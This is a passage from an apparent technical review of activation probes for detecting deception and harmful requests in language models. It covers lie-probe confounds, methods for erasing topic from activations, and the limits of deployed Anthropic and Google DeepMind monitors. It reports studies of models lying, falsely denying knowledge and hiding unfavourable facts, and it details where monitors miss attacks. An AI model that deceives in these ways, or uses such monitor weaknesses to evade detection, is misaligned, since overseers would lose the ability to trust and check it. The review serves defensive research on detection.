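- **Likelihood.** The model sees 16 rounds of yes-or-no questions with points for wrong answers, nearly all answered wrongly. The false answer to the next question is then more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her.
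- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an integer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. Other items reverse the brackets.

The older probes include one that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" and one trained on about 130,000 replies that either repeat or contradict information in the prompt. An AUROC above 0.5 means that true answers tend to score as more honest. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

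| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
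| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts plus instruction-conflicting answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the older probes in the table ranked obedient falsehoods as more honest than disobedient truths. Obedience therefore outweighed truth in their scores, though the probes may still have contained information about truth. This result also doesn't always predict how a probe handles characters. The probe with a compliance score of 0.032 still reached 0.901 when both answers came after the character's prompt, even though the true answers there also went against the prompt.

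The three confounds don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three small tests but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. The follow-up question may be the cause, because a flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round might, in character, admit to lying.

The last row of the table shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data consist of true and false statements, some negated, about the locations of cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of the examples are questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the answer is yes. The researchers inserted both answers and labelled each one true or false. Here the false answer follows the instruction and is much more likely. A classifier that judged answers only by whether they followed instructions would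 be wrong on this third of the data and right on the rest.

Adding the conflicting examples raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000, and a version without the chemistry statements did equally well, so the extra subject doesn't explain the gain. The new probe's training data had been designed to remove certain confounds, so it is less surprising that the probe passed tests of them. The shared character prompt is a harder test, and the new probe's average AUROC on it was at least 0.900 in all three models. On Gemma 3, however, one older probe did better, at 0.934, and the new probe scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* universe. The new probe is also a probe for truth, so it may well miss a model that misleads by leaving something out.

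### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) removed all differences in the replies' wording. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that four open models wrote. In its hardest dataset, some replies are lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. Others are honest denials.

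They first computed difference-in-means directions from role-play, comparing deceptive characters with honest ones. One direction, based on characters who hide their knowledge, flagged 88% of Llama 3.3 70B's lies and 95% of its honest denials. They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these, the three main role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721. Random directions often did worse, but the top 2.5% of them exceeded 0.733, so the role-play scores are not clear evidence that the directions respond to lying. Some random directions probably score that high because the identical replies still answer questions on different topics.

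A direction for knowledge did better. Al Zami and colleagues placed the same scripted denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 about private or unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. On these identical replies, the difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for a Mistral model. For the Mistral model, the top 2.5% of random directions scored 0.755 or higher. The difference-in-means direction only narrowly beat random directions on Qwen and failed on Gemma, for which there were just 34 lies.

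Topic could still contribute to this result. A classifier given only the text distinguished the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with 95% accuracy. Accuracy was 86% on a second set with more closely matched questions, and the direction found with that set was almost identical to the first. The direction also measures knowledge, not lying, so a high score indicates a lie only if the reply denies knowing the answer.

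### One direction or several?

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that when a probe built for one kind of lie misses another, the model may represent the two differently. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The probe built from the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

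The last figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe on the data used to score it, but some of the advantage is real. When they split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also ranked first on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also tested the probes on 16 artificial datasets, one for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of them, compared with about 3 by chance. Six of the 16 probes produced very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate direction for every named kind of deception.

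Natarajan and colleagues also built seven control probes for harmless behaviours such as joking, role-play and honest ignorance. Their scores clustered together, apart from those of the deception probes. This is some evidence that the deception probes don't just detect any unusual instruction. It doesn't rule out role-play as a confound, because a deception probe can also respond to role-play without its scores resembling those of the role-play control.

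The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect intent instead of content. But the two sides of each training pair contain the same fact and differ only in the instruction, which sets the role and the expected behaviour as well as the intent. In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is told to protect the company but answers an awkward question truthfully. The standard probe flags this answer as deceptive, as we would expect if it responds to disobedience.

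This confound could also explain scores below 0.5. The standard probe's AUROC was 0.374 on the part of the MASK honesty benchmark that concerns facts the model knows. Since MASK's prompts call for lying, a probe that detects disobedience will tend to rank truthful replies as more deceptive than lies.

Jayabahu shows how training data can cause such a reversal. In his game, a model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two labels are always equal. With rivals they are always opposite, so

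AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer

whatever the model represents. For a Gemma model trained by reward to lie to rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the secret value, so it may have read a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief. Still, the model had not lost the information that the first probe seemed to say was missing.

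A probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence against a general representation if truth always coincided with another property in its training data. The compliance failure of the probe trained on true and false facts is such a case, because adding conflicting examples to the training data fixed it. The other older probes may have failed for the same reason, but von Klinski and colleagues tried the fix only on this one. Failures that persist after researchers have separated truth from the other property would be stronger evidence.

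Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to particular kinds of truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, worked well on the other four. But they had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying: changing a correct answer to please the user, and making true statements when told to be dishonest. The researchers count the second as lying because it defies what the user expects. A single probe trained on all of these kinds of truth and lying together did well on each.

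Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists even though the individual probes missed it. A linear probe that works everywhere certainly exists, but the model needn't have a single general concept of deception. It could use one coordinate for factual lies and an unrelated one for lies that please the user. A probe trained on either kind would then do no better than chance on the other, but a probe trained on both could add the two coordinates and look general, even though the two representations shared nothing.

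Leaving a whole kind of lie out of training is a better test. Probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.850 on the one left out, so training on varied data helped the probes generalize.

There is also evidence of real differences between kinds of lies. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth and tested them on lies that please the user. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.62 in the chat version. A badly chosen contrast can't easily explain that drop, because the probes for both versions were trained on the same kinds of statements. Teaching the model to be an assistant seems to have changed how it represents these lies.

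### Detecting deception and changing it

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies told on instruction with lies told because a scenario gave the model a reason. For example, a model compiling factory safety logs learns that reporting an injury will bring heavy fines. In Llama 3.1 70B, the directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up information and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The directions evidently overlap, though perhaps partly because deceptive replies have similar content in both settings.

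Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also detects the more obvious traces of instructed deception. The labels may also contribute to the gap, because a language model judged the spontaneous replies by their content, while the instruction alone determined the labels for the instructed replies.

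The pattern reversed for steering, where directions from instructed deception usually had the larger effect. Probes worked best on the tokens of the reply, but the best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe for spontaneous deception was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet adding a direction from the same token raised the average rating for made-up information from 6 to 46 out of 100, while random directions left it between 4 and 7.

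These results are compatible because steering can enlarge a small difference. The probe's AUROC at that token was 0.604, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. That gap is too small to classify individual prompts reliably, but a researcher can make it much larger by rescaling the direction and adding it at many layers.

A direction can be useful for detecting lies without being a good way to prevent them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Ying and colleagues found that most directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while a general direction reduced it. The effects were small, and the test contained only factual questions, so the general direction might do better on other tests.

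Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction detects lies. Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama with one of their role-play directions in 27 scenarios where it had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. The average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. But the same role-play direction had done no better than the best random ones at telling false denials from honest denials in identical words.

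## Can topic be removed from activations afterwards?

Matched pairs and crossed designs keep topic out of a measurement by controlling which prompts go into it. Such prompts are slow to write, so researchers also try to remove topic from activations they have already collected or a direction they have already computed. The mathematics is fairly simple, but it is hard to identify which part of an activation represents topic, especially when nearly all the prompts on a topic are harmful.

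### Subtracting a topic direction

The simplest method needs a second direction that stands for the topic. If v is the direction a researcher wants to clean and t is the topic direction, the cleaned direction is

v′ = v − [(v · t) ÷ (t · t)] × t

where v · t is the dot product, computed in the same way as a prompt's score. The subtracted part is the component of v that lies along t. Two prompts that differ only along t then get the same score. The exploratory study of trust used this method to remove compliance from its trust directions.

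In the earlier worked example, the faulty direction was (1, 2.4), with harm as the first coordinate and topic as the second. A researcher could estimate the topic direction by comparing harmless questions about weapons, at (0, 3), with harmless questions about other subjects, at (0, 0). The difference points along the true topic axis, (0, 1). Removing the part of (1, 2.4) that lies along this axis leaves (1, 0), the harm axis.

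Now suppose the researcher has no harmless weapons questions and compares harmful weapons requests with ordinary harmless ones. The estimated topic direction is then (1, 3), which also contains harm. Here v · t is 8.2 and t · t is 10, so

(1, 2.4) − 0.82 × (1, 3) = (0.18, −0.06)

which is proportional to (3, −1).

| Prompt | Activation | Score with (1, 2.4) | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (3, −1) |
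|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, weapons | (1, 3) | 8.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, weapons | (0, 3) | 7.2 | 0 | −3 |
| Harmful, other subject | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless, other subject | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With (3, −1), a harmful weapons request scores the same as an ordinary harmless one. On prompts from the original sources, the AUROC falls from 0.99 to about 0.60. The subtraction has removed harm as well as topic, but a researcher might conclude from the drop that the original direction contained little except topic. Ranking pairs wouldn't help the researcher catch the mistake, because the harmful request still scores higher than the harmless one on each subject.

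*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes an extreme case of this problem in models of brain recordings. If a clinical label never varies within a person, erasing the person's identity from the activations also erases the label. The study therefore interprets the effect of erasure only where the label varies within each person. Harm also can't be separated from a topic if every available prompt on that topic is harmful. For other topics, prompts that differ in topic but not in harm are enough, and these can all be harmless. Harmless prompts are easier to write than matched pairs, but relying on them assumes that the model represents the topic the same way in harmful requests.

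### Removing the main components of neutral text

Researchers often don't know which topics or other properties to subtract. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In text that lacks the concept under study, these components should mostly reflect other things, such as subject and style. The cleaned direction is

v′ = v − Σ (v · uᵢ) × uᵢ

where each uᵢ is one of the components, scaled to length 1.

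In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) combined this step with two other precautions. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for every emotion and 12 stories per topic. The topics' contributions should therefore largely cancel when the emotions are compared. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then averaged over all the stories for each emotion. Finally, they subtracted the average across emotions from each emotion's average, which removes whatever the stories have in common.

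The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough of the top principal components to explain half the variance, and removed those components from the vectors. This reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in scores, but the main findings also held without it. The study is therefore weak evidence for the removal step, since balancing the topics may already have removed most of the topic effects.

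Sofroniew and colleagues say that some confounds in the stories probably remain. Assigning a topic doesn't determine what happens in the story, and desperate characters may run out of money more often than calm ones. The vector for "desperate" does make the model more likely to write "bankrupt". Prompts in which only a number changed give better evidence that the vectors track meaning. For example, when a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, the emotion scores changed with the dose.

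Schwarz tried a more drastic version on harmfulness, as a diagnostic. He took the components that accounted for 90% of the total squared length of activations from harmless requests, removed them from all activations, and trained logistic regression on what was left. On the 70 matched pairs, the AUROC was between 0.379 and 0.627 in three models. This is probably because harmless requests also vary in the properties that make a request harmful or harmless, such as whether the user wants to analyse something or use it. Removing the main components of harmless requests would then remove part of the harm signal. This risk is smaller for emotion, because a transcript can lack emotion more completely than a request can lack an action.

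### Whitening

Whitening doesn't need a topic direction or neutral text. It rescales activations to give every direction the same variance, which shrinks directions that vary widely and enlarges those that vary little. When researchers measure the variance within the harmful and harmless classes, the whitened difference in means is

w = S⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where S is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary, and vary together, among prompts of the same class. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula simply divides each coordinate's gap between the classes by its variance.

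In the worked example, the topic coordinate has a variance of 0.81 within each class. Suppose the harm coordinate varies around its proper value with a variance of 0.04. The whitened direction is then (1 ÷ 0.04, 2.4 ÷ 0.81), or about (25, 3). A harmful request on another subject now scores 25 and a harmless weapons question about 9, so whitening has corrected their order.

If the standard deviation of harm is 1 instead, the whitened direction is about (1, 3), which relies on topic even more than the original (1, 2.4). Whitening reduces the weight of anything that varies a lot within a class, including harm. It also doesn't help with a topic that appears in every harmful prompt and no harmless one, because that topic doesn't vary within either class. Whitening is therefore most likely to remove topic when each class covers many topics.

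Schwarz's reference data had this variety, with 3,008 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. It included none of the matched pairs. To build his whitened probe, he averaged each request's activations over its tokens, kept at most 150 principal components, and computed the whitened difference in means. The probe's AUROC on the 70 matched pairs was between 0.945 and 0.974 in three models, and the harmful request scored higher than its partner in every pair.

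The probe did less well with a fixed threshold. Schwarz set the threshold to catch 95% of the harmful requests in a separate part of the reference data, where it blocked only 1 of 479 harmless ones. He then applied it unchanged to the matched pairs:

| Model | Harmful caught, original probe (of 70) | Harmful caught, whitened probe (of 70) | Harmless blocked, original probe (of 70) | Harmless blocked, whitened probe (of 70) |
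|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 68 | 69 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 68 | 69 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 66 | 57 | 11 |

This is a large improvement, but blocking 16% to 26% of harmless requests would still be a problem for many users. On the other three sets of pairs, the whitened probe blocked 5% to 14% of harmless requests and caught only 81% to 91% of harmful ones. These figures may also overstate the probe's accuracy, because Schwarz chose it for this test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs.

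Whitening may not explain all of the improvement. Schwarz also changed the training data, the prompt format and the way of combining tokens, and he says that the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these. Another of his probes used the same reference data without this kind of whitening and had an AUROC between 0.792 and 0.909. But that probe also subtracted one layer's score from another's, so the comparison is rough. Comparing the whitened probe with a plain difference in means from the same requests, tokens and layer would isolate the effect of whitening.

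### Erasing a concept with a guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that prevents every linear classifier from predicting a chosen label, such as topic, from the activations the method was fitted on. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier's average error is at least as large as it would be if every activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are all equal, the classifier would then give every example the same prediction.

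The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

m is the average activation, and W is the whitening transformation, this time based on the variation in all the data. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along the differences between the topics' averages, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes those differences. LEACE changes the activations the least, on average, of all linear transformations with this guarantee, including those that add a constant.

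In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes of faces, such as smiling, from the activations of four image models. On the data used for fitting, a linear classifier's AUROC was exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, it was between 0.538 and 0.554, but a small neural network could still detect the attributes, with an AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903. The model's later layers might use this nonlinear information, even though a linear probe can't.

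Erasing topic can also remove information about harm. In the worked example, half of all prompts are harmful, but 90% of the weapons prompts are. The average activation is therefore (0.9, 3) for weapons prompts and (0.1, 0) for the rest, a difference of (0.8, 3). LEACE removes that direction, leaving one coordinate proportional to 3 × harm − 0.8 × topic. On this coordinate, a harmful weapons request scores 0.6, close to the 0 of a harmless request on another subject, while a harmful request on another subject scores 3.

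A better algorithm can't avoid this. Most weapons prompts are harmful, so any score that measured only harm would be higher on average for them and would help a linear classifier predict the topic. He et al. prove that whenever two labels are associated, erasing all linear information about one must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased label detectable among examples that share the other label. SPLINCE, a variant designed to preserve the second label, removes the same direction as LEACE in this setting. In the researchers' tests, linear classifiers retrained after either method performed almost identically.

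Their solution is to erase the differences associated with a label within each class. In the worked example, this means comparing weapons prompts with other prompts, first among the harmless ones and then among the harmful ones. Both comparisons give (0, 3), so removing that direction leaves the information about harm intact.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, aiming to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. A linear probe for the collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE, and 0.865 after erasure within each diagnosis. After LEACE, collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without one, just as harmful weapons requests become harder to detect in the worked example. Erasure within each diagnosis needs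 examples of all four combinations of tube and diagnosis, and only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung. A safety study would need harmless prompts on dangerous subjects and harmful prompts on ordinary ones.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, use LEACE to test whether models refuse politically sensitive prompts because they are political or because they are harmful. To erase politics but preserve harm, they fit the method on 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 non-political prompts about taboo subjects. Because both sets contain sensitive material, this is a much better comparison than political prompts against homework questions. But if the taboo prompts were more harmful on average, the erased direction would include harm, and a change in refusals could come from removing either one.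 The sample is also small for activations with thousands of coordinates. The erased label tends to leave a larger trace in new data when there are many coordinates relative to the number of examples (He and colleagues).

Erasure can also target the dataset a prompt came from. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to remove source or language from document representations, and finds that this helps most when the confound is one of the main ways the documents vary. Removing principal components instead gave less consistent gains and did much more damage to general performance. In safety data, however, source often determines the label, as it did for most of the datasets Fomin combined. Erasing source would then also erase most of the difference between malicious and benign prompts.

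Comparing an erasure with random erasures of matched size can show whether its effect comes only from the size of the edit. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this comparison for LEACE in BERT, an older language model. At layer 11, erasing negation shrank the distance between minimal pairs by about 10%, while random erasure changed it by 0.1%. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the effect, but the erased direction could still contain something besides negation.

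### Do sparse autoencoders avoid the problem?

The sparse autoencoders that Klerings and colleagues used to find grammatical features allow only a few features to be active at once. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, give the standard form:

z = σ(A(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

A, D and b are learned numbers, σ is a function that keeps most features at zero, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and z gives the features' strengths. Researchers train the network to make x̂ close to x. If the network found one feature for weapons and another for harmful intent, they could ignore the first and keep the second without estimating a topic direction from labelled prompts.

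This training does not require harm and topic to end up in separate features, though. With two features, (1, 0) for harm and (0, 3) for weapons, a harmful weapons request needs both to be active. A single feature at (1, 3) reconstructs the same request alone, so if such requests are common, training to use few features favours the combined one. Removing that feature because it looks like a weapons feature would also remove the harm, as in the failed subtraction.

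Choosing the relevant features brings the original confound back. Shi and colleagues studied reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They looked for features that differed in strength between preferred and rejected responses in safety data:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) ÷ (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total strength over the preferred and rejected responses, and C is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme values. Like a difference in means, this score reflects any difference between the two sets. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rate the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and kept 32 that got the highest rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings more than 80% of the time.

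Even an accurate relevance rating may not separate harm from topic. The top-ranked feature responded to content that contains or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. A feature that responded equally to a slur and to a moderator's question about the slur could also look highly relevant to safety. Features often seem to represent topics. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), for example, uses sparse autoencoders specifically for topic monitoring.

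Features can also be less specific than their descriptions suggest. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on 1,500 harmful prompts, using the first block of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Only 473 features were active often enough to study. Of these, 339 responded mainly to boilerplate, including one that responded to the word "here" in an opening phrase that every prompt shared. The other 134 responded to meaningful content, but each was strongly active for several categories of harm.

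Aswal and Hudelot then built filters from the 134 meaningful features. One filter flagged a prompt when any of these features was strongly active. It caught 93% of harmful prompts but also flagged 91% of harmless ones. Another required eight features to be active on the same token, and it caught 79% of harmful prompts and flagged 22% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts were general queries, so harmless questions about dangerous subjects might well have caused more false alarms. The autoencoder's training data did not include harmless prompts. A larger autoencoder at a later layer could do better, particularly if its training data included them.

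Work on larger models also gives reasons for caution. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that using individual features to explain a model's behaviour "remains quite challenging", even though groups of features were useful for steering. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that features don't always give more precise control over safety behaviour than ordinary directions, and that no single feature switched that behaviour on or off.

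Matched pairs would test more directly whether a feature represents harm. A harm feature should be stronger for a request to deploy malware than for one to analyse it, and it should respond to harmful requests on subjects that rarely appear in safety datasets. A feature that responds equally to both malware requests is probably a topic feature, whatever its description.

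## Do monitors in use still react to sensitive vocabulary?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to watch live conversations for dangerous requests. To handle topic effects, they rely on harmless training examples about sensitive subjects, on how the probe combines its scores, and on larger classifiers that check what the probe flags. Neither company erases topic from the activations in its January 2026 paper on these probes.

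### From token scores to an alarm

A monitor has to work while the model is still writing, so it can't wait for the last token of a conversation. Anthropic's probe, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, computes a score at every token t:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is a single list of the token's activations from all layers, and w and b are learned. Single-token scores are noisy, so the researchers average them over windows of 16 tokens during training. In use, the monitor keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. It raises an alarm as soon as this average passes a threshold, so the outcome depends only on the average's highest value.

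Harmful content may fill only a small part of a long conversation, which is a good reason for relying on peak scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests on very long prompts, mostly of code. A linear probe that averaged the scores of all tokens missed 99% of the attacks. Another probe applied 20 learned scoring rules and added up each rule's highest value at any token. It missed no attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a false peak that occurred only once in a million tokens would still appear in 59% of prompts that long. The researchers settled on a compromise that averages over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest window. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

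Training can also favour brief peaks in a probe's score. The labels apply to whole exchanges, although most of the text in a harmful exchange may be innocuous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each window by the exponential of the window's score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all windows. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless even if the conversation later turns dangerous. But a window that scores 4 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores −3. If the name of a pathogen predicts the label well, training puts little pressure on the probe to use the text around it.

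### Requiring windows to agree

In principle, benign examples that contain the same names should correct this. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, some of whom work at Anthropic, report that false alarms persisted even though earlier training data included plenty of benign text from the same fields. They conclude that the training rule is partly to blame. Their own rule averages the K windows with the highest scores:

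z = (1 ÷ K) × Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K highest-scoring windows

where z̄ₜ is the average score in the 16-token window that ends at token t. Training pushes z up for harmful exchanges and down for benign ones. The researchers used K = 8, but three conversations of five separate windows each, with K = 3, are enough to show the idea:

| Conversation | Window scores | Maximum | Top-3 average |
|---|---|---|---|
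| Harmless, one alarming name | 4, −3, −4, −4, −5 | 4 | −1 |
| Harmful request with follow-up questions | 3, 2, 1, −1, −4 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless, technical throughout | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 3.7 |

With a threshold of 0, the maximum flags all three conversations and ranks the harmful one last. The top-3 average no longer flags the first conversation but still flags the third.

He, Sel and colleagues also add a penalty for isolated spikes:

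penalty = Σ pₜ (z̄ₜ − μ)² ÷ Σ pₜ

The weight pₜ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for windows with higher scores, and μ is the weighted average score. With the paper's settings, the penalty is about 14 for the first conversation in the table, and it would be 0 if all five windows had the same score. The researchers add a hundredth of the penalty to the training error, but only for benign exchanges, because the evidence in a harmful exchange may legitimately appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

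The top windows can agree even when different parts of the conversation don't, because the windows overlap. In the formula, a window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, and one word with an extreme score could fill all eight top places. In use, the monitor keeps a running average, as Anthropic's does, instead of computing the top-K average. The new rule can therefore help only by changing the weights the probe learns, and some of its benefit may have little to do with agreement between different parts of a conversation. Training with windows that don't overlap would test this.

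### Results on harmless technical text

He, Sel and colleagues tested the method on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. One biology test combined 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break Anthropic's safeguards with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. Another, Bio-Conv, contained only biology conversations, some of which violated Anthropic's policy. For chemistry, they used 895 harmful requests and 3,127 harmless texts, including exam questions and chemistry conversations from WildChat. They also used six public datasets that cover high-stakes situations in general.

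Their main result is a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful exchanges detected at a 1% false positive rate, compared with a probe trained by Cunningham and colleagues' method. The abstract's wording suggests a relative gain, which would take a probe from, say, 60% detection to 81%. But the paper also reports a 16.80% gain that is a difference in percentage points, so the 35.55% may be one too. The ordinary AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, because it gives little weight to thresholds with few false positives.

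The 16.80 points are measured on a variant of the AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The reported averages imply that, for Gemma, this measure rose by about 1 point on the test with ordinary WildChat conversations and by about 27 points on Bio-Conv. This is consistent with the older probe relying on biological vocabulary, which separates the classes in the first test but not the second. The improvement was smaller in chemistry, at 2 to 3 points, and smaller still on the general high-stakes datasets.

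In a further test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 place about 64 words strongly linked to biological weapons in crossword clues, translations, typo corrections and other innocent settings. They kept the 448 prompts that another Claude model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the ordinary biology tests. The new method beat the older one by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, but ranked only second on both. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier dropped by a similar amount, so the weakness isn't limited to probes.

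The remaining mistakes resemble the third row of the table. When a user asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a disease in a novel, the older probe raised a false alarm but the new one didn't. However, most probes flagged players who wanted advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He, Sel and colleagues acknowledge that long professional discussions full of technical terms also remain difficult. Averaging more windows can distinguish a passing mention from a sustained subject, but it can't determine what the user intends.

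### Hard negatives at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues report false alarms on sensitive subjects separately from other false alarms. They call harmless prompts that superficially resemble attacks "hard negatives". Security experts collected the short ones, such as requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened or to review code for vulnerabilities. The longer ones are artificial conversations that develop like an attack but never become malicious. According to the paper, both kinds were in the training data, but its breakdown of 3,175 training examples doesn't list them separately.

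The table compares the chosen probe with two Gemini models that read the text and classify it:

| | False positives, ordinary coding prompts | False positives, short security prompts | False positives, security conversations | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 16.01% |

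The probe flagged harmless security prompts roughly 10 to 16 times as often as ordinary ones, even after training on similar examples. The percentages are consistent with 10 false alarms among 149 security prompts in one test set and 7 among 61 in the other. These samples are small, so the difference between the two rates may be due to chance. Both Gemini models showed the same pattern, which suggests that the text alone makes some of these prompts hard to classify.

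Google DeepMind also chose to tolerate false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts on the same topic as the attacks. Its overall error measure gives these false alarms a weight of 2, compared with 5 for a missed attack and 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic. The researchers used the same weights to choose the threshold, but the datasets for that step included no hard negatives. As with the thresholds that failed on Schwarz's matched pairs, the false-positive rate was low on ordinary prompts but not on hard negatives.

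In Anthropic's paper, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of a probe and two separate classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At those thresholds, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, but the paper doesn't give the size of the difference. A refusal rate for all traffic would barely reflect this problem, since few ordinary users ask about advanced biology.

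### A cheap first filter

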